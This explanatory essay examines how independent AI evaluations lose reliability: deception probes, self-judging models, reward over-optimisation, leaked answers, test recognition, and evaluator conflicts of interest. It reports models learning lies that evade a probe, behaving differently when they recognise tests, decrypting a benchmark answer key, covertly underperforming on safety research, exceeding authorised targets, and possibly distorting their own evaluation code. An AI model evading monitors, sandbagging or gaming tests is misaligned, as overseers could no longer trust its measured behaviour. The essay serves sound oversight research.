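Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, trained several deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In their best-known recipe, an instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The same factual statement follows both instructions, so the probe can only learn from how the instruction changes the activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives an example that begins "The blue whale is the...". The statements are true, so the "deceptive" half of the training set contains no lies.

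*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using activations from layer 22 and a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of 1,000 ordinary replies. On separate role-play scenarios, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, was 0.963; guessing would give 0.5. Both figures matched the original results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probes on concealed insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in safety tests.

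The recipe worked less well on Qwen3 32B. The AUROC was 0.791 on the role-play scenarios and only 0.553 on the model's answers to ten questions about topics that Chinese models tend to censor.

One reason for such failures is that a probe can learn to detect something that accompanies dishonesty in its training cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, which avoided the question of what a role-playing model believes. The probe trained on instruction pairs reached an AUROC of 0.862 when true answers followed an ordinary prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, but a detector could do well on that test by recognising the prompt. When both true and false answers followed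 the character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

In another test, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. One reply, "(13)", was correct but broke the instruction, and the other, "[11]", was wrong but followed it. On questions like this, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the correct answer as less honest, apparently because it had learned to detect disobedience.

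Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including cases in which the instructions called for a wrong answer. On Llama, it scored at least 0.976 on every test. They had designed its training cases to remove these confusions, so the result gives little evidence about whether the probe would avoid confusions nobody has thought of. It does show that outsiders can repair a probe by changing its labelled cases, without changing the system.

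*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the newest follow-up, used lies that four open models had produced themselves. Probes trained on one kind of case from Llama averaged 0.983 on that kind and 0.732 on the others. In the hardest set, Llama denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it could answer. A probe trained on instruction pairs and applied to Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936 on this set, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold chosen from ordinary replies. The evaluator would have needed labelled cases of this kind to find a usable threshold.

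Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave 0.916 without using any activations, so even the 0.936 is only a small improvement. The check did well because nearly all the lies were denials and most of the honest answers were not.

### Identical words

Comparing lies and honest replies that have the same wording is a better test of what internals add. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 replies from Llama that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, and nobody could tell them apart from the text alone.

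They built a detector for this from 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same scripted denial followed every question. They took the detector's weights from the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, so they needed no examples of lies the model had told.

| Model | AUROC on identical or near-identical denials | Level that 97.5% of random detectors did not exceed |
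|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The detector's failure on Gemma isn't conclusive, because that test had only 34 lies. Its successes on Llama and Mistral suggest that activations contain information about what the model knows, but the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the detector may partly have picked up which questions were easy. An outsider who read the questions and guessed which ones a large model could answer might also have done fairly well. The comparison with random detectors doesn't rule this out.

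### What a model may know about itself

The privileged access hypothesis is the idea that a model can use information about itself that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. In the standard test, researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model, on the same data, to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information that was not in the data. Binder and colleagues reported in *Looking Inward* (2024) that the first model did predict better.

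Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the test to what happens inside a model. In their simplest experiment, Qwen3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". An explainer model then predicted whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. The researchers obtained the labels by removing the hint and running Qwen again, so the labels did not depend on anyone's explanation. A copy of Qwen trained on known right answers was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model of similar size given the same training. Qwen without the training was right only 8.9% of the time, so its self-reports became useful only after training.

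Qwen could have an advantage in predicting its own answers without observing its own workings, because a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer by answering the question itself. This helps it predict a wrong answer but not recognise that the answer is wrong, so success at self-prediction is poor evidence that a model can judge whether its answers are correct.

Another experiment involved patterns of activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a pattern and had to describe the text that triggers it. For a pattern that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". A separate model scored the descriptions against reference descriptions:

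| Explainer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations not aligned first | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 |

Closely related models did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama did worse, but it closed most of the gap when Li and colleagues first trained a conversion from the small model's activations to the larger model's. Much of the access in this experiment therefore seems to depend on compatible activation formats, which another model can partly acquire. With complete activations from ordinary text, the conversion closed a smaller share of the gap, raising the large model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, compared with the small model's score of 49.7 on itself.

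The wider evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models did, even when the unrelated models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not write any. Garg (2026) reports in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that Li, Ye and Steinhardt (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, also found an advantage for self-access.

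By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at identifying their own sampling temperature, a setting for the randomness of their output, than at identifying another model's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may also pass the standard test, which is to predict itself better than another model does, just because it is better at the task. Training each of two models to predict both would help rule this out.

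### Asking the suspect

The results matter most to an evaluator when the model has a reason to mislead. Models that avoid or distort topics censored in China are a convenient test, because outsiders can look up the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* compared several ways to detect untruthful answers from two Qwen models:

| Instrument | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3 32B | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3 VL 8B |
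|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini classifies the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same Qwen model classifies the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same Qwen model is asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen judged its own answers fairly well, although it was trained to give bad ones. But when asked to confess, the smaller model gave reports that were worse than guessing, so evaluators need to check a self-report with the exact question they will use. GPT-4.1 Mini did best, with no access to Qwen's internals. It probably had an advantage, because the study took its reference facts from GPT-4.1 Mini's own answers, which another model then checked.

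Al Zami and colleagues report that a suspect model's judgement was also used in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition. The winner of the track that allowed access to internals detected lies using the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' main detector, which uses activations, would have come 16th of 30 on the datasets they could test, and an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs would have come fifth. A related judge can therefore be useful, but an unrelated judge with the same skill and the same transcripts might have done just as well.

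### Traits that come with the weights

A judge built from the system's weights also starts with any hidden traits those weights produce. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that such traits can spread from one model to another through what they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is given an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues sequences of numbers. Researchers then train a student model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. The trait mostly failed to pass unless the teacher and student shared a base model.

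It is uncertain how general this effect is. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper concentrated on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but some of the most reliable examples of the effect came from OpenAI's models.

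In these experiments, the student changed because researchers trained it on the teacher's output. Subliminal learning therefore gives no reason to think that a judge will pick up a trait just by reading a system's replies. The risk arises when a developer trains the judge on text from the system or from a teacher the two share. If the judge has the same base model as the source of that text, it could acquire a trait that nobody can see in the text, and removing suspicious examples might not prevent this. An evaluator would have to test the judge's verdicts against outside labels.

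Garg was concerned that the best monitor for a system might share its base model, and therefore its dispositions, values and blind spots. In Garg's experiment of November 2026, language models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a model family with the story's author also did not help a judge recognise the author's character.

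It is reassuring that the favouritism was small, but a judge whose character makes it indifferent to flattery would still overlook flattery by a system with the same character. A story has no single right score, so the shift in scores cannot show which character made the better judge. Garg had the judges assess only text, so the study does not show whether access to the activations of the system that wrote it would have helped them recognise that system's character.

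### A twin and a stranger

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 200 are false. The evaluator can pay experts to check 100 of them and must choose a model to judge the rest. One candidate is a copy of the agent with access to the agent's activations. It misses all 50 false reports that result from a trait it shares with the agent, but it catches 90% of the other 150 and wrongly flags only 2% of the true reports. The other candidate is an unrelated model that sees only the text. It catches 60% of both kinds of false report and wrongly flags 15% of the true ones.

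| | Twin | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| False reports caught (of 200) | 135 | 120 |
| Good reports flagged (of 800) | 16 | 120 |
| Share of reports flagged (truth: 20% false) | 15.1% | 24.0% |
| Most that each random expert label can be worth | 2.2 labels | 1.2 labels |

If the evaluator wants the overall failure rate and the experts check a random sample, the twin is the better choice. As long as the experts do not share the twin's blind spot, the evaluator can use their labels to correct its total, and its verdicts give more information about the remaining reports.

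The stranger becomes the better choice, despite its many false alarms, if the shared trait is rare and dangerous. Suppose the trait causes only 5 of the 200 false reports. A random sample of 100 will miss all 5 nearly 60% of the time, and the twin will never flag them. The stranger will flag about three, although the evaluator will have to find them among roughly 240 flagged reports.

An evaluator with both judges can use the stranger to choose which reports the experts should read. In the earlier case with 50 shared failures, if the judges' errors are otherwise independent, experts who read 40 random reports that the twin passed will find about three false ones. If they instead read 40 that the twin passed and the stranger flagged, they will find about ten, most of them caused by the shared trait. These ten can show what the twin misses, but the evaluator still needs a random sample to estimate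 the failure rate.

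## How independence is lost in use

Developers use scorers' verdicts to train AI systems and to choose between versions, so the systems change in response to those verdicts. An evaluator may start with a scorer whose errors are unrelated to the system's, measure those errors carefully with labels, and find a few months later that those measurements no longer apply, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

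### Training on the scorer's verdicts

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 200 are false, and a judge flags 120 of the false ones and none of the good ones. The developer discards those 120 and trains the chatbot on the other 880. If the new version writes the same mix of replies as those 880, its true failure rate falls from 20% to about 9.1% (80 in 880). But the judge, which used to catch 60% of the failures, now catches none, because the training removed all the failures it could recognise. The measured failure rate therefore falls from 12% to zero, and dividing it by the old 60% catch rate to correct for missed failures still gives zero.

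Numerical scores have the same problem. If a score is the true quality of a reply plus an unrelated error, the highest-scoring replies will tend to be both better than average and luckier than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for errors that follow a bell curve:

real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

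When quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is error. Selecting more strictly then wastes effort but never makes the replies worse.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model (a model that scores replies as people would) stood in for human labellers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As the researchers selected replies more strongly for the small models' scores, the scores the large model gave them first rose and then fell. A few badly misjudged replies can cause this. If one reply in 1,000 is nonsense that the scorer rates above everything else, a developer who keeps the best of 10 replies gets nonsense about 1% of the time, and one who keeps the best of 1,000 gets it 63% of the time.

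Those models are old, but the problem probably persists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector influences the labels a developer trains on. They built 65,000 pairs of replies, each with one honest reply and one deceptive reply that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They used 5% of the pairs to train a probe, then simulated labellers who preferred a lie to an honest reply unless the probe flagged the lie. A missed lie scored 2 points, an honest reply 1, and a caught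 lie −1. They trained mainly Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences.

When training scored replies that the model generated itself, how often the final model was deceptive depended heavily on how many lies the probe caught. The final model's replies were deceptive 8% of the time when the probe caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. The change was abrupt, at a catch rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

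The models must have learned to tell mostly lies that the probe missed, rather than simply to lie more. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe averages 2 − 3t points, which is less than the 1 point for honesty once t is above a third. The models learned to lie at catch rates far above that. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the deceptive models' replies nearly always got past the probe used in their training.

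Other conditions produced much more honest models. Deception stayed below 25% for realistic probes when the training method learned only from fixed pairs of replies. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also pushed deception towards zero, even when the probe caught only about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty and the same probe, about 90% of replies were lies that the probe missed.

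The exact thresholds will not carry over to other systems, because the models were small and the simulated labellers preferred every lie they had not been warned about, which is harsher than most real feedback. The probe also read each reply through a frozen copy of the original model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system can learn to disturb a probe that reads the system's own activations as they change during training. It does show that training on a detector can work, and that the detector's own readings don't reliably indicate whether it has worked.

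Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend an additional held-out monitor, which the developer never uses for training. The developer has to build and validate this second scorer and then leave it out of training, even if it is the better of the two. The second scorer also has to miss different failures from the first. In the example with 880 replies, a held-out judge that missed the same kinds of falsehood as the first judge would flag few of the 80 remaining false replies.

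Even a held-out scorer loses some of its independence when a developer uses it to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest-scoring version will appear almost two points better than the average. Fresh labels on the chosen version correct this, as long as the developer doesn't choose again.

### Leaked questions

Test questions can end up in the training data, especially if they are on the web. Cundy and Gleave cite GPT-3, which scored high on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Researchers later attributed that score to test data in the model's training corpus.

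A system that has memorised a leaked answer key scores higher, but it also repeats the key's mistakes. The scorer marks these as correct, so the system's errors match the errors in the labels. Evaluators can use this to look for leaks. If the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and a system gives the key's wrong answer on most of them, it has probably seen the key, unless those answers are also easy mistakes to make.

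A system with web access can find the answers during the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 — Anthropic's Most Capable Model to Date* (2026), a news summary, reports that the model identified the web-research benchmark BrowseComp by name and decrypted its answer key in 2 of 1,266 tasks. Two tasks barely affect the score, but encrypting a public answer key is evidently no longer enough to protect it.

Evaluators can keep the questions private. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, reports top scores only on private and semi-private sets, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the questions to those servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer.

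The alternative is to write new questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a security test that OpenAI built from software vulnerabilities of June to August 2026 because it was concerned that its model might have seen older ones in training. Such a test becomes outdated within months, and the next edition may be easier or harder, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable unless someone calibrates the difficulty. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its interactive puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed, which comes to about $57,500 in session fees if each person came once.

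### Questions that earlier models failed

Test writers often keep the questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. This puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage, even if every question and label is sound.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a test keeps only the 200 that A failed. If A repeats its answers, it scores zero. B scores 80% if its errors are independent of A's, and about 49% if their error correlation is 0.39, the average among the nine judges discussed earlier. A close relative of A, with an error correlation of 0.8, scores 16%. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that B was much better than A and its relatives.

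Jackson and colleagues spread this handicap by trying their questions on models from many laboratories. However, it does not affect models released after the selection, so progress looks faster than it is.

Safety tests can have the same fault when developers base them on known incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is reasonable and the fall is welcome, but the result probably overstates how much better GPT-6 Astra is at staying within limits in general, because a test modelled on earlier agents' failures is likely to bring out the weaknesses of older models and may miss new failures peculiar to the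 new one.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by selecting questions without using models. ARC Prize sets the difficulty of its games by testing people, and for the earlier ARC-AGI-2 it made sure that at least two people had solved every task. This is not completely neutral, because ARC Prize also wants tasks that are hard for AI systems. An easier remedy is to leave the models that did the selecting out of the ranking. Evaluators can also report scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions, but they will need a larger sample because most of those questions are easy and barely separate the models.

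### Fitting the set-up to the system

An agent's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. The same model can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. The table compares the standard scores with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state the harness for each entry:

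| Model | Standard harness | Score on the results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by almost 11 points in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra by about 2 in the second.

There is a good argument for fitting the harness to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products, so a test without them measures a system that few people use. A generic harness isn't neutral either,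 because it favours models that cope well with its limits.

ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it concluded that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with its maker's own memory features. ARC Prize now reports both, clearly labelled, which is surely the right solution.

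Adapting a harness reduces a test's independence only slightly if the settings existed before the test, as OpenAI's did, because nobody could have tuned them to the questions. The greater danger is that developers will fix only the set-ups that hurt their scores, which would push published scores up over time even if every fix were justified. OpenAI investigated because its score was surprisingly low, and a developer has much less reason to investigate a harness that inflates its model's score. The temptation to fix selectively grows as more buyers, investors and regulators rely on a benchmark. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) describes this reliance as turning the gaming of scores into a structural problem.

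Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the set-up before anyone sees a score and by always running the standard set-up too. Running a second harness costs more money. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and testing six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses cost about $360,000.

### Recognising the test

A test measures ordinary behaviour only if the system behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of them. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Neither expert labels nor more test cases of the same kind can correct this underestimate, because 2.8% is the system's actual rate of misbehaviour in such tests.

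Developers now report that their models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic investigated this ability in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and its tests. The model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor did. But in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2*, Anthropic says other analysis suggests that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The number of mentions is therefore an unreliable measure of recognition, because it can fall while recognition rises. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's system card reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

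Recognising a test doesn't prove that a system's score is wrong, since the system may still behave as usual. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post about GPT-6 Astra, questions OpenAI's headline alignment result partly because the model may have recognised the test. That possibility is a reason to doubt that the result applies to ordinary use, but not evidence that the model misbehaves there.

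To find out, an evaluator has to compare behaviour in tests with labelled behaviour in real use. This takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If one real task in 1,000 goes wrong, experts must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure, and the users whose work they read may object. Building tests from records of real work takes less work and makes the tests harder for the model to recognise, but evaluators can't easily be sure that no telltale details remain. Researchers can also try to suppress the recognition inside the model, but this alters the system they meant to measure.

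### Systems that work on their own evaluation

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write and repair software, including the software that evaluates those agents. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*). *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the system card, credits Anthropic's openness but argues that the company acknowledged the circularity without resolving it.

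The disclosure doesn't show that the model distorted any result. But a model could do so unintentionally if it repairs software the way people often do, by investigating results that look wrong. If the scoring code has ten bugs that each wrongly fail 1% of replies and ten that each wrongly pass 1%, their effects cancel. A model that expects to do well will notice the undeserved failures more readily than the undeserved passes. If it fixes nine bugs of the first kind and two of the second, its score ends up seven points too high, even though every repair was correct.

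Deliberate distortion is now harder to dismiss. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the model did poor work on safety research without revealing it. Building evaluations is safety research, and a bug that an agent left in on purpose may look just like an honest mistake. The faked diamond measurements in Roger and colleagues' tampering benchmark represent a similar danger.

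Independence can also be lost in grading. *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1* complains that most of Anthropic's card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. The earlier evidence on self-preference doesn't settle whether such grades are too generous, but even a strict judge will miss some of the system's errors if it has the same gaps.

The best protection is to keep the evaluation code, the labels and the logs where the system can't edit them, so that a person or an unrelated model has to approve each change. Before accepting a change, they can rerun the scorer on a few hundred old cases with trusted labels and read every case whose verdict has changed. This would catch undeserved passes as easily as undeserved failures, as long as the old cases include both. The main drawback is that it takes time, which Anthropic was short of when it turned to the model for help.

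### How often to recalibrate

A scorer's error rates measured on one chatbot can mislead on another, so each new version of the system needs new labels on its own replies. If the scorer is a judge model, its maker may also update it without notice. Rerunning the judge every week on the same labelled cases will reveal this without any new labels.

A modest sample is enough to detect a serious change in a judge. If a chatbot fails on one reply in eight, 240 random replies will contain about 30 failures. With that many, an evaluator can tell a judge that catches 60% of failures from one that catches 90%, although the margin of error is about 18 points. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI releases on 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026. At that pace, calibrating once per release would mean about ten calibrations a year, or 2,400 expert labels for each scorer.

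A developer who trains on the scorer has to recalibrate during training as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far training can usefully go before the scorer's errors take over. They measured distance as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the system's replies have changed. If M is the number of labelled comparisons behind the scorer and K is the distance allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

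√(the smaller of log M and K)

The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. If we ignore a factor for how well labels carry over to new prompts, 10,000 comparisons support a distance of about 9.2 and 20,000 support about 9.9. Doubling the distance from 9.2 would take 100 million comparisons. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but a large reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

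Collecting ever more labels before training is therefore a poor way to keep a scorer reliable. The theorem doesn't cover labels that a developer collects along the way, so it can't be used to work out exactly how often to recalibrate. Such checks can still need few labels. In the example of the chatbot trained on 880 replies, experts who read 200 of the new version's replies would find about 18 false ones, and the judge would have flagged none of them.

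## Independent evaluators and disclosure

A developer that measures its own system can choose which tests to run, when to repeat them and which results to publish. Moving the work to an outside evaluator removes the developer's control over those choices, but it doesn't make the scorer more accurate.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of its replies. An outside evaluator grades them with a judge model from the chatbot's developer. The judge shares many of the chatbot's misconceptions and misses half of the failures, so the evaluator reports 5% despite being organisationally independent. The developer uses a public program that compares replies with an outside answer key and almost never makes a mistake. The program's errors are independent of the chatbot's, but the developer decides which results to publish. It runs the program on ten random samples, each with a standard error of two percentage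 points, and publishes only the lowest result, which will be about 7% on average.

Expert labels on a random sample would correct the 5% figure but not the 7% figure, because the verdicts behind the 7% were right. To correct the 7%, a reader needs the other nine results.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment. Outside assessors provide this only if they use their own methods, and they often can't. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a recent case in which staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and took no payment. Their main measurement, however, used Anthropic's own version of an index of benchmark scores. On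 that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Both explanations concern the instrument, and METR's financial independence from Anthropic doesn't help determine which is right.

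METR also accepted free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models) and used them mostly for data analysis. This is a small worry if somebody can rerun the analysis, but a larger one if the analysis relied on a model's judgement.

Readers can't check much of the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

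### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard for such work. Its central condition, in section 2.2, is that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

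An evaluator can therefore have some ties to the developer and still count as independent, provided the developer doesn't control it and readers know about the ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter about shares. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped to develop AEF-1, describes how it puts the standard into practice. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited, it has to disclose this in its public report. It may accept money to cover its costs, but never money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. Developers see the report before publication and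 can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. The report also lists the evaluations, the software and settings, the results and the period of access.

None of the provisions that SecureBio highlights concerns the choice of scorer. An evaluator might read the duty to disclose tools and settings as covering the name of a judge model, but it could follow every practice on SecureBio's list and still grade a Claude model with a Claude judge. The practices guard against a developer's influence over people, but a judge model can bring the developer's influence into the verdicts even if no one at the evaluator is compromised.

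The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors and to be able to speak directly to its board. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This last condition may be the most useful for catching errors, as long as the organisations don't all use the same judge.

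### Money, jobs and the next invitation

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that if the companies sold oil or tobacco, few people would accept a charity as a sufficient barrier between investors and evaluators.

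People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman then searched for loopholes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The founder also worries that a critical report would mean no further invitations. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

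The employment question leaves the clearest gap, because it covers only people who hold both jobs at once. Conflict-of-interest rules elsewhere usually look back some years; the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment described above, and that METR could still answer "No" on the checklist. But METR disclosed those discussions in its own report, so the general duty to disclose apparently worked where the checklist failed. That duty still depends on evaluators volunteering awkward facts. The Forum could close the gap by adding a question about past jobs and current offers.

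Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the company Goodfire as one of its evaluators, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard on this point, since it says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but it would probably allow a minority stake too.

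The criticism about funding is harder to answer with a checklist. The Decoder reports that AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its director, Miles Brundage, presents these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but a sceptic could still reasonably ask how much they gave.

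Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map of connections doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding. The argument is about whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement. Part of that question can be tested. If evaluators with and without industry ties graded the same few hundred transcripts, and experts labelled those transcripts blind, a difference in leniency would show up as a difference in error rates. This comparison couldn't detect a decision not to run an embarrassing test, because such a decision leaves no transcripts to grade.

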